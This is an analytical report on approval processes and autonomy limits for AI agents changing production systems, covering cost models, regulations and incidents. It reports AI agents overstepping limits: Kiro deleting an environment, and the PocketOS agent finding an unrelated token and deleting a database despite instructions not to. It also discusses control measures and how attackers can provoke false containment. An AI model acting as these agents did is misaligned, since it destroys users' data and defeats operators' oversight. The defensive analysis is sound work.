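*Change enablement in the cloud*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends automating much of this review. A team certifies a deployment pipeline that tests a particular kind of change, installs it and reverses it if something fails. The pipeline can then deploy such changes on demand without new approval. This works well for certificate renewals, which are nearly identical each time. But if an AI agent makes a firewall change unlike any before it, the pipeline can confirm that the new rule installs correctly, but nobody has considered whether the company should have that rule.

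AWS also offers a rule of thumb that resources deployed without a human trigger should need no change ticket. The rule is meant for extra servers that software starts when demand rises, all copied from one image that stays under change control. Applied literally to an AI agent, it would exempt every change the agent starts on its own, and those are the changes that most need review. A safer test is whether a person has already approved the content of the change.

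### A firewall change from request to approval

Suppose an agent that audits a company's firewalls finds a rule allowing every office computer to connect to the payroll database. It proposes to allow only the three servers it has identified as running payroll. This would stop an attacker who took over a laptop from reaching the database directly. But if the agent has overlooked a server, some staff may not get paid.

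Software checks the proposal against the company's impact classes and marks it as high impact, because payroll is a critical service. The agent can't choose the class itself, since it could then avoid review by labeling a risky change as routine.

The approver first needs the exact difference between the old rule and the new one. Here the old rule admits 65,536 addresses and the new one admits three. This comparison should come from the firewall's configuration instead of the agent's summary, which might leave out details such as a change in rule order. Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches a connection, so moving a rule up the list can change what gets through even if its wording stays the same. Cloud tools can produce similar previews. AWS's change sets show whether a proposed change would delete or replace running resources.

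The next step is to check the affected services. The agent found three servers in 90 days of connections, but a full year of logs includes a fourth, a standby machine in another city that connected once, during a disaster drill. A network engineer might dismiss that connection as noise, but the person responsible for payroll would recognise it, so the change needs approval from both. The agent adds the fourth address and submits a new version.

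The test results should show what the agent tried and on which version. On a copy of the firewall, all four servers can reach the database and an ordinary laptop can't. A trial payroll run also succeeds, which is better evidence than a successful connection because it tests the whole service.

The rollout plan sets the time and order of the change. This change starts on a Tuesday morning, when payroll staff are at work and no payment is due, and covers one of the company's two firewalls first. The rollback plan specifies what triggers a reversal, who can order it and how long it took in testing. If a payroll server loses its connection for two minutes, the on-call engineer restores the old rule, which takes 40 seconds.

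A bad firewall change can also lock out the engineer who is supposed to reverse it. To guard against this, the firewall can automatically restore the old rule unless someone confirms the new one within ten minutes. AWS wants every automated change model to include a rollback plan, though it acknowledges that some changes are hard to reverse.

Identity changes carry a similar danger. If an agent requires all administrators to use a new login method and the method fails, nobody can log in to undo the change. The approver should confirm that an emergency account exempt from the new rule works, and find out who holds its password. The exact difference between the old and new settings must also name the people and programs that gain or lose access, because removing one group from an administrator role appears as a single line even if that group contains twenty others.

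The approver also has to look for security problems, even if every service keeps running. NIST's control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires approvers to explicitly consider security and privacy effects before approving a change. For example, an agent could fix a broken payroll connection by opening the database to the whole company, and every payroll test would pass.

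### Approving one exact version

The approver's work is wasted if the change that runs on Tuesday differs from the one they read on Monday. The approval system can prevent this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. Altering a single character produces a different fingerprint. The approver then signs a record such as

approval = signature over [hash of the change, hash of the current configuration, target firewall, expiry time]

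On Tuesday, the program that makes the change recomputes both hashes. It also checks the signature, the target and the expiry time, and stops if any check fails. After a successful run, it marks the approval as used so the agent can't apply the same change again.

The second hash protects against changes made by somebody else. Suppose another engineer edits the firewall on Monday evening and adds a rule that depends on the old payroll rule. The agent's proposal is unchanged since the approver saw it, but it would now have a different effect. Because the configuration hash no longer matches, the change goes back for another review.

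This could become a nuisance on a busy firewall, because any edit would cancel every pending approval. A team can instead hash only the rules that affect the same machines, but it then has to identify those rules correctly.

A change that refers to something by name can also keep the same fingerprint while its effect changes. For example, a rule might admit a group called "payroll servers" instead of four addresses. Anyone who later adds a machine to that group changes what the rule does without altering its text. A script that downloads the latest version of another program has the same problem. The request should therefore list the group's members and specify the exact version of every component.

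The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a related weakness. If an agent's permissions are checked only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request and signing approved commands. Shajari's version numbers for agent permissions apply the same idea to the agent's authority as a whole.

Mandatory review depends on where the system blocks unapproved changes. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control* contains an older version of the NIST control, in which automated mechanisms can block a change without the required approvals. A ticketing system that only records approvals can't stop an agent with an administrator's credentials from changing the firewall. The agent must have no way to reach the firewall except through the mechanism that blocks unapproved changes.

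### Amazon's Kiro interruption

In December 2025, a change made without this kind of check caused a 13-hour disruption to a system that AWS customers use, according to *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

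Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. Afterwards the company introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

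Amazon and the employees disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which fits the employees' description. In its public statement, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But an agent inherits that role and can act on a bad plan before anyone else sees it, so a permission error matters more when an agent uses the account.

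Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. That prompt wouldn't replace a second person's approval, because the engineer running Kiro would answer it. A preview might have helped more, since AWS's change sets can show that a change would delete a live environment. Neither Amazon nor Rosner-Uddin reports whether anyone ran a preview.

The strength of the new safeguard depends on what "peer review for production access" means. If a colleague reviews each change, that reviewer could have refused the deletion. If a colleague only approves an engineer's access, the engineer and any agent using the account may still be free to delete things.

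Rosner-Uddin's sources described a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The public evidence therefore supports one small AWS interruption involving an agent, which is little evidence of how often agents cause outages.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

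Amazon's shopping site had several outages in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for.

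The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. But Amazon said in a statement in Rogelberg (2026), *‘Proceed with caution’*, that those engineers don't need senior sign-off. It separately said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

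Other reporting may explain part of the contradiction. Roytburg cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. If that is accurate, the extra review depended on the importance of the system and not on whether an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could truthfully deny a special rule for AI users while still requiring more approval. The reported rule for junior engineers remains disputed.

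A rule based on the system's importance is also easier to enforce, because the deployment system can always identify which service a change affects. A rule based on AI involvement would rely on engineers, who may not remember, or may not want to say, that an AI suggested a particular line.

According to Amazon, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already between the AI and the system and did not stop the mistake. A senior reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was outdated or saw the page's date beside the advice. Amazon adds that its systems let the error spread further than they should have, a problem that requiring approval would not fix.

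Senior review also requires senior people with time to do it. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* notes that several engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents they had to handle each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruptions. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human review breaks down because people are inconsistent. That view is compatible with mandatory peer review if reviewers see only a few important requests, but much less so if every AI-assisted change needs a signature.

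### Whether approval prevents failures

The best-known research on approval boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software teams. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams needing outside approval released changes less often and took longer to restore service, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The programme's 2019 survey found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

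These results are a good reason to doubt that boards make ordinary software releases safer. They don't show that boards cause poor performance, since a company with frequent outages may set up a board in response. The surveys relied on teams' own reports, predate today's AI agents, and covered software delivery in general, where one bad change rarely locks out every administrator.

The research is less discouraging about review by colleagues. AWS cites evidence that peer review within a team can control risk as well as an advisory board does, and concludes that organisations can delegate approval to teams. AWS has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for automating changes. The result is still plausible, because a colleague who works on the payroll firewall can read the rule itself, while a board with forty items on its agenda probably reads a summary.

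More recent evidence suggests that checking AI-assisted changes is more important than it seemed, but it doesn't settle who should do the checking. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in the stability of software delivery. Later models are much better at writing code, so the figure may no longer hold. How a team presents changes for review may also matter. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single requests, which favours reviewing a complete change request at once.

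None of these studies compares outage rates for AI-proposed infrastructure changes with and without a second approver, so the case for mandatory review currently rests mainly on the size of the possible loss. An organisation could test the effect of a second reviewer on medium-impact changes by randomly assigning some to one and comparing how many in each group it later had to reverse.

### How long a review is worth waiting for

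A review can prevent a bad change, but waiting for it can leave a weakness open. Let q be the probability that a proposed change is harmful, c the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from a harmful change. The review costs r in staff time and takes t days. On each of those days, attackers have a probability h of exploiting the weakness and causing a loss D. For short delays, the review is worth having when

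q × c × L > r + h × t × D

This formula, unlike those for confidence thresholds, allows for reviewers who miss harmful changes. Suppose 2% of proposed changes are harmful, a harmful one costs $500,000 and a review costs $300. A reviewer who catches 60% of harmful changes prevents an expected loss of $6,000 per change, or $5,700 after the cost of the review. Suppose also that an attack through the weakness left open during the review would cost $2 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each day. Each day of waiting then costs an average of $2,000, so the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 2.9 days.

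| Reviewer catches | Daily chance of attack | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 2.9 days |
| 60% | 1% | 6.8 hours |
| 13.6% | 0.1% | 13 hours |
| 13.6% | 1% | 1.3 hours |

These values are invented, except for the 13.6%, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. In general, better reviewers justify longer waits, and active attacks justify much shorter ones. With the first row's values, a three-week notice period like Emory's would add $42,000 in risk to avoid $6,000 in expected damage. Such a schedule is reasonable for replacing a working system but not for fixing a vulnerability that attackers can reach.

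Attackers exploit some flaws faster than others. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. Of the flaws first exploited after a patch came out in 2023, attackers used 12% within a day of the patch and 56% within a month. These figures cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited, so an unpatched flaw won't necessarily be attacked within a week.

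The 2023 figures probably overstate how much time defenders now have before attackers exploit a flaw. An AI agent has since turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help, and attackers already exploit some flaws before a fix exists. A five-day approval process for every patch would be too slow for the most dangerous flaws.

Many infrastructure changes are less urgent than patches. The overly broad payroll rule may have existed for years, so two more days add little risk, while a mistake in changing it could stop everyone's pay. A team can also reduce the risk during a review. If a patch for a remote-access server needs two days of testing, an engineer can restrict the server to known addresses in the meantime. This lowers the daily chance of attack and makes the longer review acceptable.

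### Emergency approval with a later review

When a change can't wait even a few hours, emergency approval shortens the review beforehand and leaves the rest until afterwards. Metro State University's process still requires somebody to assess and authorise the change quickly, with documentation and a full review afterwards. The older NIST text explicitly includes emergency changes and changes that fix flaws in change control.

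Suppose attackers start exploiting a flaw in a company's remote-access gateway at two in the morning. An agent proposes blocking all internet traffic to the gateway, which would cut off 600 people who work from home. The on-call manager sees the exact command, the evidence of the attack, the number of people affected and the command that would reopen the gateway. The manager approves only that exact command, and the system runs it.

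At nine, a network engineer and the manager responsible for remote access review the decision. They check whether the attack was real and whether a narrower block would have stopped it, then decide whether to keep, replace or reverse the change. They should also use their conclusions to update the rules. If they would always approve this response to this kind of attack, they can authorise it in advance, within fixed limits.

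A review afterwards can't undo permanent damage, so emergency approval is best suited to reversible changes. If attackers have reached a database, the on-call manager can disconnect it and leave the decision to wipe it until morning. Some emergencies will force an irreversible choice, which still needs approval from the most senior person the company can reach.

Temporary changes need an end date, but not all of them should expire automatically. An emergency administrator account should, because a forgotten account leaves a way in. When a block on an attacked server reaches its end date, the system should keep the block and call somebody, because letting it expire unnoticed would reopen the server.

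An emergency route is also tempting for anyone who finds normal approval slow. Metro State University lists a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning. When agents request changes, a rising share could also mean that the agents or their users have learned which words get a change approved quickly. An agent may report evidence of an emergency, but a person or a fixed rule should decide whether there is one.

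### Who requires a person's approval

In non-binding guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that AI agents never carry out high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, without a person's prior approval. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

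The voluntary guidance that CISA and partner agencies issued in December 2025 covers operational technology, the systems that run physical processes such as water treatment. It recommends limiting AI's active control of these systems without a human in the loop. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through their existing change process. The agencies are more cautious about AI that directly adjusts equipment, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also say that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions for these systems.

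Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and its only two-person rule applies to certain remote biometric identification systems.

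Most security agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act treats AI as high risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water or electricity supply. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. A tool that only isolates infected computers would therefore normally be exempt on this ground. A system that also adjusts pressure in a water network would not, because cybersecurity isn't its only purpose. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties themselves, so the status of borderline products is open to dispute.

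The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure and similar uses.

Older rules on IT changes matter more for most security teams, because they apply whether a person or an AI proposed the change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. Its technical standards require those who approve a change to be independent of those who request or implement it. A bank would struggle to meet that requirement if its AI agent proposed, approved and installed its own firewall rule. The standards also require firms to reassess emergency changes afterwards.

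In North American electricity, the reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators of the more important grid control systems to authorise and document changes to their approved configurations. They must work out beforehand which security controls a change could affect, and check afterwards that those controls still work. A companion standard, CIP-007, gives them 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or plan other protection. That timetable reflects the danger of disturbing equipment that runs the grid, but it is much longer than Mandiant's five days, so operators need temporary protection while they test.

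Public bodies and government contractors have similar duties. Tarleton State University's *CM-3* applies a Texas state security standard that requires the university's change process to cover impact assessment, authorisation and emergency changes. Truyo reproduces guidance that US defence contractors should track, review and approve configuration changes before putting them into production.

These change rules generally require approval but don't say that a human must give it, since their drafters had little reason to imagine anything else. A company could try to satisfy them with approval from a second AI agent. To rule that out, its own policy has to state which changes need a named person's approval, and its deployment system has to reject approvals from agents' accounts.

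## Limits on autonomous action on production systems

A company that requires a person's approval for major changes can still let an AI agent make smaller ones alone. It then has to decide in advance how much damage the agent may do when it is wrong, and build controls that keep the damage below that level. The main reason to accept this risk is the speed of attacks.

### How fast intruders move

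Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine on a network to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another case the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of getting in. *Los ciberdelincuentes ya usan IA y pueden requerir solo 27 segundos* (Expansión, 2026) reports that the average was 48 minutes in 2024. It adds that the average covers only intrusions in which CrowdStrike saw the attacker move between machines, and that the company didn't attribute the 27-second case to AI.

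Other companies time different parts of an attack. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team, handled more than 750 major cases in the year to September 2025. The fastest quarter of intruders took 72 minutes to start stealing data, down from 285 a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. In 27 cases that Elastic confirmed, attackers logged in with stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infecting a computer, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026).

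Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*, reports that an AI agent took 12 minutes and 42 seconds to complete a whole attack on a decoy system that Amazon runs to study intruders.

People can be far slower. In September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to first respond and another nine to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person, so a staffed SOC should do much better. But even a SOC that answers every alert within an hour would be too slow for the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data.

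The strongest case for autonomy rests on this speed and the low cost of wrongly isolating a laptop. In the earlier workstation example, waiting for a review did no damage, and the agent needed more than 75% confidence to act alone. If an intruder would do $5,000 of damage during the wait, the threshold falls to about 3%.

These speed figures come from companies that sell security products, and three-quarters of Unit 42's intruders took longer than 72 minutes. Acting quickly also helps only against detected attacks. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) describes 338 million simulated attacks on live systems, only 14% of which raised an alert. Existing defences blocked many of the others, but an agent that waits for alerts would not have responded to any of them.

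### How often automatic containment is wrong

Vendors say much less about their own mistakes. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, which can contain an attack without approval, acts only above 99.99% confidence, according to Cyber Security News. If those confidence scores are well calibrated, at most one containment in 10,000 is wrong. But 99.99% is a threshold rather than a measured accuracy, and Microsoft would need about 30,000 containments in a row without an error to confirm that error rate.

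Microsoft may well have that many across its customers, but Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks do not appear to have published a measured rate of wrong containments. The Cyber Security News article also credits Microsoft's product with a 300% decrease in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks. A likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%, so the article's figures may be unreliable.

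Without a published error rate, a company has to measure the agent's errors on its own network. When setting limits, it should also assume that the agent will one day make the same mistake many times in a row.

### Limits that apply before an action runs

An agent proves to other software that it may act by presenting a credential, often an API token (a string of characters that programs accept in place of a password). A narrow, short-lived token might let it isolate one laptop within the next ten minutes. If an attacker steals the token, or the agent misunderstands its task, the token still permits only that action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share, and then impersonate a trusted agent.

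Narrow credentials do not limit an agent that can find a broader one, for example in a file on the same computer. A short-lived token can expire before the agent has undone a mistake, so rollback needs its own credential.

A separate program should check each of the agent's requests against a list of permitted actions and targets. It might allow the agent to isolate a laptop but not the login server, even if the agent's credential would work on both. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that models in a 2026 OpenAI test acted outside their intended environment. This is a reason to enforce such limits outside the model.

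A list that limits which machines an agent may touch is only as accurate as the company's records. A list of forbidden machines may omit a payment server installed last week. A list of permitted machines is safer, because any machine missing from the records is then off limits. But it can also go out of date, for instance when warehouse staff start using an ordinary desktop on the list to print every shipping label.

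A cap on how many actions the agent can take in an hour limits the damage from a repeated error. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated cleanup job that had no such cap. Cloudflare announces some customers' own internet addresses to the rest of the network, and the job was supposed to withdraw address ranges that customers no longer wanted announced. A faulty query gave it a list of every customer's ranges. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, a quarter of the total, in 50 minutes, and some customers' services became unreachable.

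Cloudflare's staff had previously removed ranges by hand, so a cap of 20 an hour would probably not have hindered anyone, and it would have limited the job to withdrawing about 20 ranges instead of 1,100. Cloudflare has since said it will add a circuit breaker, which stops changes that happen too fast or too broadly.

A cap can't prevent a single disastrous action, though. It also fails if each agent has its own counter, since ten agents with a limit of five can isolate 50 machines between them.

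Simulation shows what an action would do before it runs on the real system. A trial run of Cloudflare's job could have shown that it would delete all 4,306 customer ranges, which an engineer would surely have questioned. Simulation fails when the copy differs from the real system or nobody tests the right case. The mock data in Cloudflare's test environment didn't expose the fault, and its engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but not a job that changed customers' data by itself.

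### Limits that apply while a change spreads

In a staged rollout, a change goes to a small group of machines first and reaches the rest only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company tries new software on its own employees' traffic, then on growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. Staging limits the harm from errors that testing missed. It fails if the first group is unlike the rest, or if a fault takes longer to appear than the wait between stages. It also suits patches and firewall rules better than containment, because an intruder on ten laptops can keep using the other nine while the agent tries isolating one.

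Health checks between the stages determine whether the rollout continues. At Cloudflare, each team must define in advance which measurements count as success or failure. These checks can miss a fault if they measure the wrong thing. For example, a firewall change might leave every website running but block a payroll job that runs once a month. Missing data should also count as a failure, because a crashed machine may stop sending data.

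If a check fails, automatic rollback restores the previous version without waiting for a person, which shortens the outage. Rollback does not work if the affected machines no longer start, or if the change deleted something that the old version needs. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw, so the system should alert somebody at once.

Expiry ends a containment measure after a set time unless a person extends it. If the agent wrongly isolated an employee's laptop on Friday afternoon, the employee would be back online that evening instead of on Monday. But if the attack is real and nobody extends the measure in time, the intruder can get back onto the network.

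A stop control lets a person revoke the agent's credentials, cancel its queued actions and block new requests. The agent must not be able to change this control or break the systems the control runs on. A recovery tool can easily depend on the thing that has failed, as Cloudflare found during an outage in November 2025. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used another Cloudflare service that was down. The company's security systems also kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company has since built backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

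A stop control doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Columbus suggests timing how long a team takes to shut down its own agents, which would at least show how many more actions an agent could take before a person stopped it.

### Five workstations an hour

Suppose a company lets its agent isolate at most five workstations in any hour. The agent may never isolate a payment server or a domain controller (a server that checks logins across a Windows network). Each isolated workstation comes back online after four hours unless a person extends the isolation.

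In the worst case, the agent isolates five healthy workstations every hour until someone stops it. Each comes back after four hours, so at most 20 are offline at once. At $50 per lost hour of work (the earlier $200 per workstation, spread over four hours), the harm would be as follows.

| When someone stops the agent | Healthy workstations isolated | Hours of work lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first hour | 5 | 20 | $1,000 |
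| At the end of the fourth hour | 20 | 80 | $4,000 |
| At the end of a full day | 120 | 480 | $24,000 |
| No cap, 5,000 workstations at once | 5,000 | 20,000 | $1,000,000 |

These figures assume that staff work around the clock and that nobody releases a machine early, so the real cost would usually be lower.

Small details of the policy affect these limits. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent could isolate five workstations at 9:59 and five more at 10:00, and up to 25 could be offline at once. The agent could also keep one employee offline all day by isolating the same laptop each time it came back online, so isolating a machine a second time should require approval.

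Some workstations are also worth far more than $200. If the five belong to ambulance dispatchers, people could die. Those workstations belong on the excluded list, as do the machines the SOC would use to stop the agent.

The table covers only the harm from acting wrongly, but the same limits also make real attacks harder to contain. If malware reaches 50 workstations, the agent can isolate only five and must leave 45 connected. When the agent reaches the cap, the system should therefore alert an on-call analyst who can raise it.

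The company's agent also can't isolate a domain controller under attack. Columbus describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an attacking AI agent turned to the domain controller 29 seconds after defences blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later, the attacking agent had taken five scrambled passwords from the server. Under this policy, the company's agent could at most isolate a workstation the attack was coming from, so a person with authority over the server would have to respond within minutes.

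The four-hour release is the riskiest part of the policy. The Dutch institute took 19 hours to respond, so a machine isolated at the moment of detection would have come back online about 15 hours before anyone acted. If a missed attack costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, releasing a workstation is cheaper than keeping it offline for another four hours only when the chance of an attack is below about 1%. A company with analysts on duty day and night can keep the four-hour limit if the system alerts one of them before the release. A company without night staff could delay the release until the next morning, since few people need their workstations overnight.

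### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when a credential didn't match.

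The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy of its database. On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

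In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a long-lived token and that one request was enough to delete the volume. Abdelwahab disputes two of Crane's complaints, including the claim that the backups were gone. Railway also kept copies at another site, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway on this point.

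Crane also wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes for scripts limit which projects or environments a program can reach, but he doesn't say they limit what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the production environment, a token for that environment alone might still have been able to delete the database.

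The table below compares the controls at PocketOS and Railway with what each could have done.

| Control | In place? | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to run destructive commands | Yes | No, the agent ran one anyway |
| Token that can only manage web domains | No | Yes |
| Barrier between the staging agent and production | No | Yes |
| A person's approval for deletions | Not in the API | Probably, if that person recognised the volume |
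| Cap on deletions | No | No, one was enough |
| 48-hour delay before permanent deletion | Only in Railway's dashboard | Yes, if someone noticed in time |
| Stop control | Unknown | No, nine seconds is too short |

Crane lists the lack of a rate limit among Railway's failures, but a rate limit would not have helped, because one request was enough to cause the damage. The delay is the most useful addition because it works even when every earlier control has failed. Railway has since extended it to the API.

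An executive at the security company Mondoo argues in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that a staging agent should never receive credentials that reach production. That is good advice, but PocketOS hadn't given its agent the token, so companies also have to keep such tokens out of any file an agent can read.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The PocketOS agent chose the wrong action, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly did. But ordinary security updates can do more damage without any AI agent if they reach every machine at once.

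CrowdStrike's software monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows machines, then withdrew them 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the rules had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

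Withdrawing the rules protected machines that hadn't yet received them but didn't repair the rest. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, administrators had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the process. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines to be back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new rule that examined 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20. The program crashed when it looked for the last one. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so neither the tests nor several months of use had exposed the problem. CrowdStrike's software for checking new rules also missed the problem because it assumed there would be 21 pieces of data.

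CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, beginning with its own machines. It didn't do this for detection rules, which it had designed for responding quickly to new threats. If the rules had gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. A test on the company's own computers might have prevented any crashes on customers' machines. CrowdStrike now releases these rules in stages too, and customers can choose when to install them.

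### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage also began with an attempt to protect customers, in this case from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually releasing a change that let its firewall inspect larger requests when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, they turned it off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds.

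Turning it off triggered an old programming error, and websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began returning error pages. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident within three minutes, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare's engineers had rolled out the change that looked risky in stages, but skipped the stages for one that looked harmless. A rule that exempts harmless changes depends on somebody recognising them, so staging every change is safer. Cloudflare now stages most of its internal configuration changes. Its systems should also keep using the previous configuration when they can't read a new one.

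The outage also shows how a stop control can fail. The engineers followed the standard procedure for using a killswitch, which quickly disables a faulty firewall rule, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on this type of rule. A team that relies on a killswitch for its AI agent should therefore test it on every kind of action the agent can take, including half-finished actions.

An AI agent that released CrowdStrike's rules or disabled Cloudflare's tool would have caused the same damage. Staged rollout would have limited that damage regardless of who made the change or how good their reasons were.

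Both of these faults appeared almost immediately, so a staged release could have caught them with only a short wait after each stage. Four stages with 15-minute waits would have delayed full protection by an hour. Attackers exploit some flaws within a day of a patch, and a staged release leaves some customers unprotected for longer, but an hour's delay is worth accepting to avoid outages on this scale.

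### Attackers who provoke a response

An attacker who knows how a containment agent works can deliberately cause false alarms. The case for fast autonomous containment assumes that false alarms are accidental. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that carefully constructed inputs can cause an AI system to make wrong classifications and respond dangerously. If an attacker can make healthy machines look infected, the company's agent will take them offline.

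An attacker could easily cause many wrong isolations if an agent acts at 3% confidence, which weakens the argument for acting on such weak evidence. Requiring stronger evidence, including some that the attacker can't alter, makes wrong isolations harder to cause but also slows the agent's response to real attacks.

The five-workstation cap limits the harm an attacker can provoke to $24,000 a day, the same limit as for accidental harm. But an attacker could exploit the cap by provoking five isolations and then attacking from a sixth machine. The agent would be unable to respond for up to an hour, about twice CrowdStrike's average breakout time. The company could prevent this by limiting the agent to three isolations on ordinary alerts and reserving the other two for cases with much stronger evidence.

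### When reversible actions are costly to undo

Containment is also harder to reverse than it looks if other systems depend on the machine or setting involved. In Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, an engineer stopped the cleanup job at 18:46 UTC, but the last customers didn't recover until 23:03. Some customers could restore their address ranges themselves in Cloudflare's dashboard. This didn't work for about 300 ranges because the job had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to restore those settings.

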